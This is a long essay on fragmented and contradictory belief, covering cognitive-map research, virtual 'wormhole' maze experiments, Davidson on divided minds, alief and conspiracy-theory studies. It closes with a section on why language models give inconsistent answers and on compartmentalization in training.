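In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats learn a maze by forming a "cognitive map" of it. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel later argued that this map is in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. As *New Approaches to 3D Vision* explains, they thought the map followed Euclid's geometry, was centered on the world instead of the animal, and was built on an innate framework. Such a map is the spatial version of the unified model of belief, because it gives each place a single position and so all its distances and directions must be consistent.

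Barbara Tversky's rival metaphor is a collage of spatial knowledge from many sources, including maps people have seen, routes they have walked and facts about which state is west of which. In her view, the pieces need not fit together, and some are distorted. *Distortions in memory for maps* (Tversky, 1981) describes two habits that distort them. People mentally line up things that are near each other, so they tend to place Rome south of Philadelphia, although it is farther north. They also straighten tilted things. San Francisco Bay slants, and people who mentally turn it upright place Berkeley east of Stanford, although it is slightly west.

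The best-known mistake of this sort comes from a 1978 study by Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, who asked people for the direction from one city to another. People tended to say that Reno, Nevada, is northeast of San Diego, California. Reno is actually more than 200 kilometers farther west, about 17 degrees west of due north from San Diego. Most of Nevada lies east of California, and people seem to have assumed the same was true of the two cities. Stevens and Coupe found similar errors when people learned invented maps whose borders suggested the wrong direction.

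The mistake has at least three possible explanations:

- People have one map, and Reno is in the wrong place on it.
- They have no stored direction between the cities and work one out when asked, using what they know about the states.
- They have separate pictures of the region and use different ones for different purposes, as Lewis did.

A single wrong answer is not enough to decide among these, because a map can be wrong and still be consistent. A 1985 study by Hirtle and Jonides has the same limitation. They asked people about landmarks in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and found that people underestimated distances between landmarks they thought of as belonging together, compared with distances between landmarks in different groups. A map with the groups squeezed together would produce the same answers. Better evidence would be a set of answers that no map could produce.

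### An impossible triangle

Ian Moar and Gordon Bower looked for such answers in 1983. They asked residents of Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles at which certain streets met. Three of the streets formed a large triangle:

| Corner | Actual angle | Average estimate | Angle implied by the other two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67° | 84° | 14° |
| Second | 63° | 78° | 8° |
| Third | 50° | 88° | 18° |
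| Total | 180° | 250° | |

The angles of a triangle with straight sides add up to 180 degrees, so the estimates were 70 degrees too large in total. As with Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, any two of the estimates could be right, but not all three. People judged each angle to be closer to 90 degrees than it was, perhaps because they expect streets to form a grid. *The Role of Grid Schemata in Memory for Large-scale Environments* (Moar, Hamer and Woods, 1983) investigated this expectation.

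Averaging cannot have created the inconsistency. If each person's three angles had added up to 180 degrees, the three averages would have too, and random errors would tend to cancel out. But someone with a consistent map could have given these answers if they remembered the streets as curving between the corners, or if their map was right but they shifted each angle toward 90 degrees when reporting it. The shift would have to be uneven, since the estimates moved 56 percent of the way to a right angle at the second corner and 95 percent at the third.

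People's judgments of distance can also contradict each other. In experiments that Edward Sadalla and colleagues published in 1980, people judged an ordinary place to be closer to a well-known landmark than the landmark was to that place. These judgments can't both match a single map, because the distance between two points on a map is the same in both directions. But Baumann and Mallot (2023) point out in *Metric information in cognitive maps* that a consistent mental map can lead to inconsistent answers if people read it in a biased way. Suppose someone's mental map puts a café 400 meters from the cathedral, and they habitually subtract 10 percent from any distance *to* a landmark. They will say it is 360 meters from the café to the cathedral and 400 meters back.

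These people were inconsistent, but nothing suggests their answers changed with the setting. The Cambridge residents gave one answer about each corner. This fits Hoek's view that people can answer several small questions without asking the larger one that would expose the conflict.

### Walking through a wormhole

*Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which the place itself was impossible. People wearing headsets walked through a virtual hedge maze, 11 meters across, in which corridors led from a home point to eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase. For about half of the 39 people in the first experiment, the maze contained two invisible "wormholes". Walking through one moved a person to a spot 6 or 10 meters away in the maze and rotated the maze by 90 degrees, with no visible jump. Everyone practiced walking from home to each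 object along a direct corridor with no wormhole, so they had the information they needed to learn where the objects were.

A simplified layout, with invented distances, shows why no flat map can represent such a maze. The cactus is 4 meters north of home and the bookcase is 4 meters west, so the straight line from the bookcase to the cactus runs northeast. But a corridor also leads due north from the bookcase and, after 2 meters and a wormhole, arrives at the cactus. The corridors meet at right angles at all three corners, so the triangle's angles add up to 270 degrees.

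People learned the wormhole maze about as quickly as the ordinary one, needing 1.8 practice trials per object compared with 1.6. When a wormhole offered a shorter route between two objects, they took it 84 percent of the time. They walked an average of 6.4 meters on these trips, while people in the ordinary maze walked 12.3 meters between the same objects. Nobody in the first experiment reported anything odd about the space. In the second, one person out of 11 mentioned "wrinkles".

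To test what people had learned about directions, Warren and colleagues had them walk to one object, made the hedges disappear, and asked them to walk straight to another. In the ordinary maze, people's directions were off by an average of 4 degrees. In the wormhole maze, they were off by 37 degrees in the first experiment and 42 in the second, always toward where the wormhole would have put the object. Relying entirely on the wormhole route would have produced an error of 45 degrees.

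On any single map, the direction from the cactus to the bookcase is exactly opposite to the direction from the bookcase to the cactus. When people walked between objects both ways, the directions they chose were about 9 degrees away from being opposite in the ordinary maze, but 75 degrees away in the wormhole maze. The second experiment also tested groups of three neighboring objects. In 66 percent of cases, people put the object near a wormhole on the wrong side of its neighbor.

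Warren and colleagues conclude that people learn a labeled graph, which is a network of places joined by paths. Each path has a rough length and each junction a rough angle, but these lengths and angles need not be consistent with one another. To take a shortcut, a person adds up the lengths and turns along a path they know. The idea builds on *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014), which found that people who explored an ordinary maze could take routes they had never traveled. They usually chose the shortest route, so they must have known roughly how long the paths were.

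These people come close to having contradictory knowledge, because the direction they looked for the cactus depended on where they started. But each of their answers matched something they had experienced in a maze that was itself inconsistent. Princeton has an ordinary layout, so an inconsistent environment doesn't explain Lewis's contradictory beliefs.

### One bent map

The wormhole results are evidence against an accurate map, but perhaps not against a distorted one. Widdowson and Wang (2022), in *Human spatial learning strategies in wormhole virtual environments*, argue that a person could fit an impossible maze onto a flat map by changing some of the maze's lengths or angles, and that such a map can also put objects in the wrong order.

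The simplified maze shows how well this can work. Someone could keep the three lengths (4, 4 and 2 meters) and give up the right angles. The result is a narrow triangle with angles of about 76 degrees at the cactus and the bookcase, and 29 degrees at home. If this person judges directions by the corridor they have just walked along, they will make nearly the same errors as someone with a graph:

| | Accurate map | Bent map | Graph | People in the real maze (two experiments) |
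|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error toward the wormhole | 0° | 31° | 45° | 37° and 42° |
| How far opposite walks are from being opposite | 0° | 61° | 90° | 75° and 86° |

Baumann and Mallot made the same comparison for the full maze, using a computer to find flat maps that matched its lengths and angles as closely as possible. Their map and the graph predicted people's directions about equally well. The average errors were 15 degrees for the map and 12 for the graph in the first experiment, and 2 and 6 in the second.

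They argue that the map is the better theory because it did much better on a standard statistical score. That score adds a penalty for every number a model needs, and they counted 162 numbers for the graph and 82 for the map. With ten people in the first experiment, the penalty for the 80 extra numbers is 80 × ln 10, or about 184, which is the entire difference between the two scores (406 − 222). But all of the graph's numbers came from the maze itself, and none were adjusted to fit people's answers, so it seems wrong to penalize it so heavily. The computer also found two possible maps, and Baumann and Mallot used the one that fit people's answers better, although the other fit the maze better. Neither theory looks better supported than the other.

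In the simplified maze, the theories differ most at home, where the cactus and the bookcase are 90 degrees apart on the graph but only 29 degrees apart on the bent map. None of the shortcut tests started there. If people stood at home with the hedges removed and pointed to the two objects in directions about 90 degrees apart, that would be evidence against the bent map.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people form a single map. Ericson and Warren's *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge* (2020) used a maze in which some corridors alternated between short and long versions, so the same object was sometimes near and sometimes far. Someone making a single map should have placed the object at its average position, but people's shortcuts did not shift in this way. By contrast, *Spatial memory distortions for the shapes of walked paths* (Du, McAvan and colleagues,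 2023) had people walk a virtual hallway that should have crossed itself but never did. When people pointed back to the start, they tended to answer as if some parts of the hallway had been longer or shorter, so that it would not have crossed itself.

*Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for a single map. Sixty-four people explored two virtual rooms side by side. For half of them, the rooms secretly overlapped by a meter, so that together they were larger than the space that contained them. These people drew maps very similar to those drawn by the other group, who had explored ordinary rooms. The objects in each overlapping room formed a rectangle 1.31 times as long as it was wide, but in the drawings the ratio was 0.95, as in the ordinary rooms. When asked to imagine standing at one object and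 point to another, people who had explored the overlapping rooms were off by an average of 45 degrees, compared with 17 for the other group. They did worst when the overlap nearly reversed the true direction. McAvan and McNamara conclude that these people had formed a consistent but incorrect map.

However, everyone drew their maps on a flat screen, where an overlap is hard to show. The same people had also walked to the remembered positions of invisible objects, and missed by only 34 centimeters on average, about the same as the people in ordinary rooms. They may therefore have known the true shape of each room well enough to walk around it but not to draw it, like Elga and Rayo's witness, who picks out one face and describes another. But the walls and paintings in the rooms could also have guided their steps.

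Glennerster (2020), in *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments*, compared two models of how people pointed in mazes with wormholes. One was a single distorted map. The other, which fit best, was also distorted but let each region rotate independently. This model most resembles Lewis's case, since his pictures of Princeton differed by a rotation. It also suggests that people can manage with regions that don't line up by following corridors from one to the next, without knowing how the two are oriented relative to each other. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people could usually take the shortest route through impossible mazes, even though an earlier study had found gross errors in pointing there.

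### Answers built along the way

In *Spatial Survey Estimation is Incremental and Relies on Directed Memory Structures*, Meilinger, Strickrodt and Bülthoff (2018) had people learn a route through a virtual city by walking it several times in one direction, then asked them to point to distant places along it. Their first answers were faster and more accurate for places farther along the route than for places behind them. Later answers seemed to continue from the previous one. Both results suggest that people worked out the direction by following the route in their heads. If they had read it off a mental map, the order in which they learned the places should not have mattered.

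This helps to explain many inconsistencies without assuming that people hold contradictory beliefs. Someone who works out the way from the café to the cathedral, and later the way back, goes through different steps and can make different errors. Those errors can make the two answers conflict even if the person had no conflicting answers stored in memory.

Building answers on the spot is still compatible with fragments as Elga and Rayo understand them. If someone builds answers from different pieces in different places and reliably gets the same conflicting results, an access table needs two rows to describe that person. Two rows would not explain errors that vary from one attempt to the next. The wormhole experiments found some of both patterns. People's average errors tended to be in the same direction, but one person's attempts typically varied by about 30 degrees, even in the ordinary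 maze.

### People who never join two routes

Some people don't combine what they know about two connected routes, even after weeks of practice. In a 2006 study, Toru Ishikawa and Daniel Montello drove people along two routes in an unfamiliar neighborhood once a week for ten weeks. From the fourth week, they also drove them along a road that connected the routes. Some people knew the directions between places accurately almost from the start, others were still poor at it after ten weeks, and relatively few improved much over that time. In 2014, Steven Weisberg and colleagues found a similar range in a virtual town. One group could point accurately to places on the same route and on the other route, another could do so only for places on the same route, and a third was poor at both.

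The people who could point accurately only within a route probably don't have a single map that is equally noisy everywhere, since such a map should not be so much less accurate between routes than within them. They seem to have two separate bodies of knowledge, though, unlike Lewis's, the two do not conflict.

Familiarity alone does not seem to make people's knowledge more map-like. *Egocentric Dominance in Spatial Representations* (2026) found that people consistently preferred to think about a place from their own point of view, even as they got to know it better. Accurate knowledge of a place also doesn't require one overall frame of reference. *Different Types of Survey-Based Environmental Representations* (2023) distinguishes people who fit a whole route into one layout from people who keep a separate frame for each stretch, aligned with their direction of travel. Both groups represented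 the route accurately, but disorientation impaired only those with separate frames, and a second memory task impaired only those with an overall layout.

A similar separation occurs when one space is inside another. In 2003, Ranxiao Wang and James Brockmole studied people moving between a building and the campus around it. As people entered one space, they worked out which way they were facing in it and lost track of the one they had left. They had temporarily lost a belief about where the campus buildings were, which they could recover, rather than holding two beliefs about it at once.

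### Two norths

Brain studies also suggest that people store spatial knowledge in parts that belong to a larger whole. Kim and Maguire (2018), in *Hippocampus, Retrosplenial and Parahippocampal Cortices Encode Multicompartment 3D Space*, had people learn where paintings hung in a virtual gallery with several floors. People were faster at judging positions within a room. The front of the left hippocampus represented where things were in a room, and other areas, including the back of the hippocampus, represented where the room was in the building. In Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2021), *Partially overlapping spatial environments trigger reinstatement in hippocampus*, people learned three virtual cities that shared some stores, and their brains represented a shared store differently in each city. One would expect a divided mind to represent a street that appears on two maps this way, but a store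 can be in two cities without contradiction.

Lewis had contradictory beliefs about which way was north, and other people also misjudge that direction. *The Map in Our Head Is Not Oriented North* (2015) tested pedestrians in a familiar area where the roads ran at a slant to the compass. They had trouble pointing north, and their guesses tended to run either parallel to the roads or at right angles to them. The same tendency could explain Lewis's contradiction, since Nassau Street and the railroad also ran at a slant. If he took north to be at right angles to the street when he was on it, and parallel to the tracks when he was on the train, he would have ended up with two mental maps a quarter turn apart. But the pedestrians' guesses alone show only that people get north wrong. To show a contradiction like Lewis's, a pedestrian would have to point in different directions for north beside two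 roads while insisting that the roads were parallel.

Recordings from rats come closer to his pattern. Rats have "head direction" cells, each of which is most active when the animal faces a particular way. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2024) reviews evidence that the same room layout can indicate north to these cells in one context and south in another. The cells almost always shift together, so the rat's sense of direction stays consistent within each context. Jeffery concludes that the cognitive map is "a mosaic of fragments", some more accurate than others and some overlapping. *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices* (LaChance and Hasselmo, 2024) reports that some direction cells responded to two opposite directions when identical landmarks stood at opposite ends of a space, while cells in the entorhinal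 cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, kept to a single frame of reference.

When a change of context reverses a rat's otherwise consistent sense of direction, the effect is very like what fragmentationists say happened to Lewis between the street and the train. But the rat may take the two contexts for different places, in which case its two senses of north do not conflict, whereas Lewis knew that he was in Princeton both times.

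## Do people with contradictory beliefs still count as believers?

Nobody who heard Lewis give directions in Princeton would have doubted that he had beliefs about the town. Yet on some theories he should not have had any, because a believer's attitudes have to fit together and his did not. Fragmentation offers a way around this problem:

1. A person can have beliefs only if most of what they think and do fits together.
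2. Many people contradict themselves, so no single coherent set of beliefs explains everything they do.
3. But their beliefs divide into fragments, and each fragment is coherent and explains what they do in certain circumstances.
4. Coherence of this divided kind is enough for having beliefs.
5. So these people are believers, although they contradict themselves.

Egan instead starts from the assumption that people with divided minds have beliefs, and he requires any theory of belief to respect this. For example, a theory shouldn't define belief in terms of a decision theory that assumes a unified mind. This is a reasonable requirement for a theory of human belief, but it doesn't explain why someone whose mind is coherent only within separate fragments should count as a believer when someone with no coherence at all would not.

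### Why believers have to be coherent

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known defense of the first premise, in essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He argued that what a belief is about depends partly on its relations to other beliefs. Someone can't think that a piece of ice is melting without knowing a good deal about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and connected with water. Someone who believes it is about to rain and wants to stay dry should also be more likely to take an umbrella. If a state had none of these connections, we would have no reason to call it a belief about ice or rain. Davidson concluded that being broadly rational is "a condition of having thoughts at all".

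We can tell what someone believes even if the beliefs are not true or sensible. Coming home from work at Princeton one day, Davidson walked into the house next door by mistake. He was slightly startled when his neighbor's wife offered him a drink, but she often visited. He noticed that someone had rearranged the furniture, which his own wife did from time to time, and then that much of it was new. He realized his mistake only when he saw that the stairs and the fireplace had switched sides. His explanations were wrong, but we can easily tell what he believed because they all fitted his assumption that he was at home.

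Believing a contradiction is harder to make sense of than holding two contradictory beliefs. Davidson allowed that a man can believe he is bald and also believe he is not. But Davidson thought that nothing the man could say or do would be good enough evidence that he believed he was both bald and not bald. Lewis made the same distinction, and both explained it by treating the mind as divided.

Davidson divided the mind for a different reason. He wanted to explain how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. This is common between two people. Suppose a gardener grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbor into the garden. The gardener's wish causes the visit, but the neighbor comes to see the flower and may not know about the wish. Davidson thought something similar can happen within one person if parts of the mind are separate enough.

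Davidson's example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has good evidence that he will fail again. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on knowing the examiner until he believes that he will pass. His wish to avoid pain caused this belief but isn't evidence for it. Carlos also has to remain aware that the evidence points to failure, because that awareness keeps him looking for reassurance. Davidson therefore proposes a boundary in Carlos's mind between the conflicting beliefs, which also shuts out the principle that one should go by all of one's evidence. Lewis's two pictures of Princeton were active at different times, whereas both of Carlos's attitudes are active at once and one helps sustain the other.

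Davidson admitted that dividing the mind goes against his own method of interpreting people, which starts by assuming that they are consistent. *Davidson on rationality and irrationality* (1999) argues that the division is also inconsistent with his holism, the view that a belief depends on its place among other beliefs. One version of this objection is that if each belief gets its content from the beliefs around it, beliefs on opposite sides of a boundary may not be about the same thing. Carlos might then not have conflicting beliefs about one driving test.

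Davidson's best reply is that the parts of a mind overlap. Both of Carlos's beliefs depend on nearly everything he knows about tests, examiners and cars. Lewis's fragments overlapped too, since both concerned the same street, railroad and town. But this reply works only for small divisions, because the more Carlos's two sets of beliefs differed, the less reason we would have to say that they concerned the same test.

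The overlap also makes the first premise easier to satisfy. A person with one contradiction among thousands of beliefs is already largely coherent, whether or not those beliefs are divided into fragments. Davidson could therefore count Lewis as a believer without first explaining how Lewis's mind was divided. Fragments still help explain Lewis's contradictory beliefs, because they specify which one he would act on when a stranger asked him for directions.

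The philosopher John Heil thinks that simpler accounts of irrationality make Davidson's division of the mind unnecessary, but *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* disputes this. Heil's case involves someone who acts against their own better judgment. Davidson's example is a man who gets off a tram and goes back to a park to move a branch, although he thinks it isn't worth the trouble. This man has all his reasons in mind, so Heil may be right that we can explain his behavior without dividing his mind. Lewis is harder to explain this way because he did not have his three beliefs in mind together.

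### Beliefs, habits and aliefs

A coherent pattern of behavior might also come from something other than belief, such as skill. Elga and Rayo's cyclists, who steer one way but say they steer another, may each have a mistaken belief about steering and an excellent skill at it. If most divided people are like this, their beliefs do not conflict and the third premise is false.

Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, describes many reactions that conflict with a person's beliefs without being beliefs themselves. One example comes from the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. People would not step onto it if they seriously doubted that it would hold, yet one visitor clung to a security guard and didn't dare move toward the middle. Gendler calls the state behind such a reaction an alief. It links a representation, a feeling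 and a readiness to act, here the sight of a drop, fear and an urge to retreat. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets off all three together, whatever the person believes.

In a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people saw sugar poured into two bottles, then chose which one to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". Although they knew that both bottles held sugar, they were reluctant to eat any from the one labeled cyanide. Four years later, Rozin and colleagues used a label that said the contents were *not* sodium cyanide and *not* poison. People were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from that bottle, though somewhat less so. Believing this label could not have given them the idea that the sugar was poisonous, so merely reading the word "cyanide" seems to have been enough to make them reluctant.

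Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home. While telling the friend that she didn't have it with her, she began searching her bag for the wallet so she could put the cash in it. Egan's friend, who went upstairs to use the computer during a power outage, may have been in a similar state.

Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, uses two tests from the philosopher Stephen Stich to distinguish beliefs from other states that carry information. The tests are whether people can normally report the state and whether they can combine it with almost any belief to reach new conclusions. The information the visual system uses to judge depth fails both tests, because nobody can report it and it leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, mostly about what is nearer or farther away. Glüer and Wikforss similarly argue in *Aiming at Truth* (2013) that an account of belief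 should include its role in theoretical reasoning as well as in action.

Lewis's beliefs about Princeton pass both tests. He could say which way the railroad ran and could have used this to work out which side of the train would get the afternoon sun. The frightened visitor to the Skywalk can report her fear, but she doesn't reason as if the glass were about to break. If she did, she would warn the other visitors to get off.

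The firefighters probably count as believers too. They could say that a back-burn would climb the hill, and they would presumably use that prediction to decide where to stand. It is less clear whether they had a general belief about back-burns, because nobody tested whether they could state the rule they were following or use it for anything else. The laboratory learners are a weaker case because they used their rules for only one task. They applied each rule to winds they had not seen before, so the rules were more flexible than a reflex, but a skill at predicting the right number would explain their answers about as well as a pair of beliefs about fire.

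Philosophers disagree about whether alief is a separate kind of state. Thompson thinks unstated beliefs, together with states like those used in vision, can explain Gendler's cases. Albahari's *Alief or belief?* (2014) argues that the answer varies, so someone with a phobia of heights may need a different description from someone who merely hesitates on the glass. Schwitzgebel would describe many of these people as in between believing and not believing. The disagreement matters for the argument about believers because if a person's conflicting reactions are not beliefs, the person's beliefs were consistent all along and need no defense.

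### Convictions that seem to conflict

Opinions that people sincerely state are less likely to be mere habits. Science education is a good place to look for conflicts among such opinions, because children often begin with theories they later learn are wrong. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to the old theory when someone learns the scientific one. They published their main experiment the following year in *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*.

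According to Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements from astronomy, evolution, genetics and other fields. Science and people's early intuitions agreed on half of the statements and disagreed on the other half. The students were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed. For example, adults take longer to confirm that the earth orbits the sun than that the moon orbits the earth, and under time pressure many deny that the earth orbits the sun. Shtulman, one of the researchers, concluded in a passage quoted by Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* that scientific knowledge serves "to mask, rather than replace" early intuitions.

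The delay is good evidence that the intuitions survive, but not that people still believe them. It also suggests that the two theories are not very well separated, and that both answers come to mind and compete. If the childhood answer were in a separate fragment, a person using the scientific fragment should be able to reply at once. People also switch between scientific and everyday explanations depending on the context, which is closer to what Lewis did. But a student who hastily denies that the earth moves, and would take it back a second later, has not shown a settled belief that it stands still.

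Conspiracy theories seem to provide more dramatic contradictions. In *Dead and Alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) found that among 137 participants, the more strongly people believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more strongly they believed that someone had murdered her. In a second study of 102 people, belief that Osama bin Laden was already dead when American forces raided his compound correlated with belief that he was still alive. Wood and colleagues attributed the second result to a broader suspicion that the authorities were covering something up, which made both stories more attractive.

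Other researchers took these correlations to mean that many people believe both stories. But a correlation can arise even if nobody does, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people rate two theories about Diana from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Number of people | "She was murdered" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |

The correlation between the two ratings is about 0.52, although nobody agrees with both theories. The positive correlation comes from the 80 people who reject both. The other 20 each agree with one theory and disagree with the other, so the correlation among them is −1.

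Real data look much like this. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies with 7,641 people, which measured belief in 28 pairs of contradictory theories and in the official account of each event. The overall correlations were always positive, but mostly because of people who believed the official accounts. In the first study, people who rejected the official account showed a clear positive correlation for only one of eight topics. For theories about Hitler's death, their correlation was −0.64. Those who rejected the official account of Diana's death rated the theory that the government killed her 3.68 on average, and the theory that she faked her death only 1.31.

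In the second study, though, which had 5,261 Dutch participants, belief in two contradictory alternatives had a correlation of 0.33 among people who rejected the official account of climate change. When van Prooijen and colleagues combined their studies, the correlation among people who rejected the official accounts was negative, especially for theories that disagreed about whether someone was dead or alive. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*, van Prooijen calls people who believe contradictory theories "the exceptions, not the rule".

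*Still Very Much Dead and Alive* criticizes how earlier studies measured incoherence and reanalyzes 8 studies with 8,590 participants, using a stricter definition of incompatible theories and a measure based on probability. Probabilities are a better guide to incoherence than correlations. Someone who is sure of a cover-up could coherently assign a probability of 0.4 to Diana having been murdered and 0.4 to her having faked her death. Assigning 0.7 to each would be incoherent, because the probabilities of two theories that can't both be true can't add up to more than 1.

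Fragmentation would not help much to explain a person who did have a credence of 0.7 in each theory. In these studies, the questions about both theories came one after the other on the same questionnaire, so no change of circumstances could account for the change of opinion. Such a person might be careless or just expressing distrust of the authorities.

A better candidate for divided conviction is a Muslim physician whom Everhart and Hameed described in 2013. He rejects the theory of evolution "at home", where rejecting it expresses his religious identity, but accepts and uses it "at work". The legal scholar Dan Kahan discusses him on the Cultural Cognition Project website as a case of "knowing disbelief". Kahan had become interested in such people through a climate science test he gave to a national sample of Americans. The highest scorers disagreed with one another more than the lowest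 scorers did about whether humans are causing global warming.

Kahan asked for explanations, and Lewandowsky, who had run the firefighter experiments, replied by email. He thought partitioning probably explained a lot, since his experiments had shown that people could contradict themselves quite deeply without noticing. But he thought the physician was different, because people like him usually have some understanding of their two views and can even describe them. Kahan agreed and proposed a way to tell the cases apart. An expert with partitioned knowledge would probably admit a mistake when someone pointed out the conflict, whereas a knowing disbeliever would see nothing to correct.

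Kahan's distinction is useful, though he only predicted how the experts would react and did not report a test. The distinction also leaves open whether the physician contradicts himself. The physician called the theory he rejects "an entirely different thing" from the one he uses, and if he is right, his two attitudes do not conflict. He might also accept evolution only for the purposes of his job, much as a listener can play along with a story about a gold tooth. The climate test has a similar limitation, because a person can know what climate scientists have concluded without agreeing with them.

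Conspiracy theories and early intuitions therefore give the second premise little support. The firefighters and Lewis remain better examples of people with contradictory beliefs, although their beliefs are about hillsides and streets rather than matters of conviction.

### How much division a believer can survive

The fourth premise can't be true of every division, because we could fit enough fragments to any behavior at all, as Egan warned. Four features make the premise more plausible:

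- Each fragment is coherent. Davidson's point about ice applies within a fragment, since a belief needs compatible beliefs around it to be about anything in particular.
- The access conditions are stable. Otherwise we could choose a convenient fragment after seeing what the person did, which was Norby's complaint.
- There are few fragments compared with the number of actions they explain, which rules out a separate map for every street corner.
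- The person has some capacity for integration. Davidson thought that a contradiction is irrational because it violates the person's own standards, and people show that they have those standards by treating a conflict as something to resolve.

None of these features sets an exact threshold for counting as a believer. Davidson thought intelligibility was a matter of degree and that no fixed list of principles separated believers from everything else. The features are also more convincing together than separately. For example, a large, coherent fragment would do little to explain behavior if it came and went at random.

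The people described so far have these features to different extents:

| | Coherent fragments | Stable access conditions | Few fragments | Capacity for integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis in Princeton | Yes | Yes, the street and the train | Two | Yes, he revised his beliefs |
| Expert firefighters | Apparently | Yes, the description of the fire | Two | Not tested |
| Learners with separate rules | Yes, within one task | Often, but some people changed from one test to the next | Usually two | Sometimes |
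| The Muslim physician | Apparently | Yes, home and work | Two | He knows of both views but keeps them |

Lewis has the strongest claim to count as a believer, but his case is also the least well documented, since Egan supplied most of his behavior. The laboratory learners provide the best evidence that the fragments are coherent and few, though Yang and Lee's forecasting experiments suggest that the conditions under which learners accessed each fragment were less reliable.

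Researchers know least about integration. The students who saw the fire diagram late mostly kept their shortcut, while the people who sorted words switched as soon as they learned what the groups were. Neither experiment showed people two contradictory answers of their own and asked them to choose. This would be simple to do with the firefighters and would also test Kahan's prediction that they would admit a mistake.

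A person who failed this test on one subject might still have beliefs. If a firefighter saw both predictions side by side and could not reconcile them, each prediction would still rest on a great deal of knowledge about wind, slopes and flames. But if a person failed to integrate beliefs on every subject, it would be unclear whether all the beliefs belonged to the same person.

### One subject or two

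Egan asks what pattern of division, if any, would justify saying that a body has more than one agent, or no lasting agent at all. He can imagine clear cases from science fiction, such as a body with one agent by day and another by night, but he doesn't think it is easy to draw the line between these cases and ordinary people.

The features that make fragments look like real systems of belief also make them look more like separate believers. Suppose each of Lewis's fragments had been a complete picture of the world and had reliably guided him in its own setting. We could then say that one subject walked along Nassau Street and another rode the train. Each would be consistent, so this would no longer be an example of someone with contradictory beliefs. Two people can disagree about which way is north without either of them being inconsistent or irrational.

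Davidson faced a version of this problem because he modeled the divided mind on two people, one of whom lures the other into a garden. Critics of Freud had complained that dividing the mind turns its parts into little people. Jean-Paul Sartre suggested that responsibility would lose its point if we attributed actions to these parts instead of to the whole person. Davidson answered that a part of the mind doesn't have to be an agent and needs only enough connected beliefs and desires to explain certain effects. His view that the parts overlap supports this answer, since two agents would not normally share nearly all of their beliefs.

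Lewis's fragments shared his memories, his plans and most of his beliefs. When he noticed the conflict, he gave up two of his beliefs without having to persuade anyone else. This suggests that overlap and integration make a divided person one subject, and that both come in degrees.

Imagine a woman who promises at noon to call her brother that evening. If she forgets, she is one person who has broken a promise. But suppose she loses all memory of the day every evening, and reads the note she left herself as a message from a stranger whose promises have nothing to do with her. If she also has different plans and friends in the evening, and nothing anyone says can bring the two sets of memories together, it becomes reasonable to say that there are two subjects.

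None of the people in the experiments come close to this. A firefighter who expects a back-burn to climb a hill and a wildfire to run down it has the same job, colleagues and wish to get home safely in both cases. Ron, the chess player who gives bad advice, can't even be two agents taking turns, because he plays and advises at the same time. If a classmate lost by following his advice, the classmate could reasonably ask why Ron hadn't recommended the kind of move he was making on his own board.

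## How language models contradict themselves

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also give conflicting answers to the same question. A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that might come next. It writes by picking one of the likely words, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often many billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the model on an enormous collection of text and adjusts the parameters to make the words people actually wrote more probable. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. After that the parameters normally stay fixed, so the model can draw only on what it learned in training and on the prompt, the text of the current conversation.

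Language models are trained on text by many authors, who disagree about many things. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model can infer from a prompt what sort of author is likely to have written it, and continue as that author would. The same model could then write as a believer in one conversation and a skeptic in the next. In the same year, Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson showed how a model can be inconsistent without switching authors. They trained models on texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs, and the models roughly reproduced how often the authors asserted each sentence. Suppose three authors write about Princeton, and each accepts a different two of Lewis's three beliefs and denies the third. Each author is consistent, but two out of three accept any given belief, so a model that asserted whatever most of them believed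 would assert all three and contradict itself. A model that gave each belief a probability of two-thirds would still be coherent, so the contradiction in this example appears only when the model asserts the majority view outright.

When two of a model's answers conflict, the prompts may have given it access to different information or led it to write as different characters. The conflict may also be due to chance, because chatbots normally pick words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt in two ways. Researchers can check for chance by repeating each prompt, which is easier with a model than with a person because the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts.

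### The same text in several vocabularies

A language model trained on the same information in several forms may have to learn it several times. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, define compartmentalization as treating different presentations of one subject, such as the same facts in English and Swahili, as partly or completely separate things to learn. To study the extreme case, they encoded ordinary English web text in up to eight artificial vocabularies. A language model represents each word or word fragment as a number. If "apple" is number 5 in the original list of 16,384, it becomes number 16,389 in the second vocabulary, and so on. Each passage uses a single vocabulary. All the vocabularies have the same grammar and describe the same world, but when training starts, nothing marks 5 and 16,389 as the same word.

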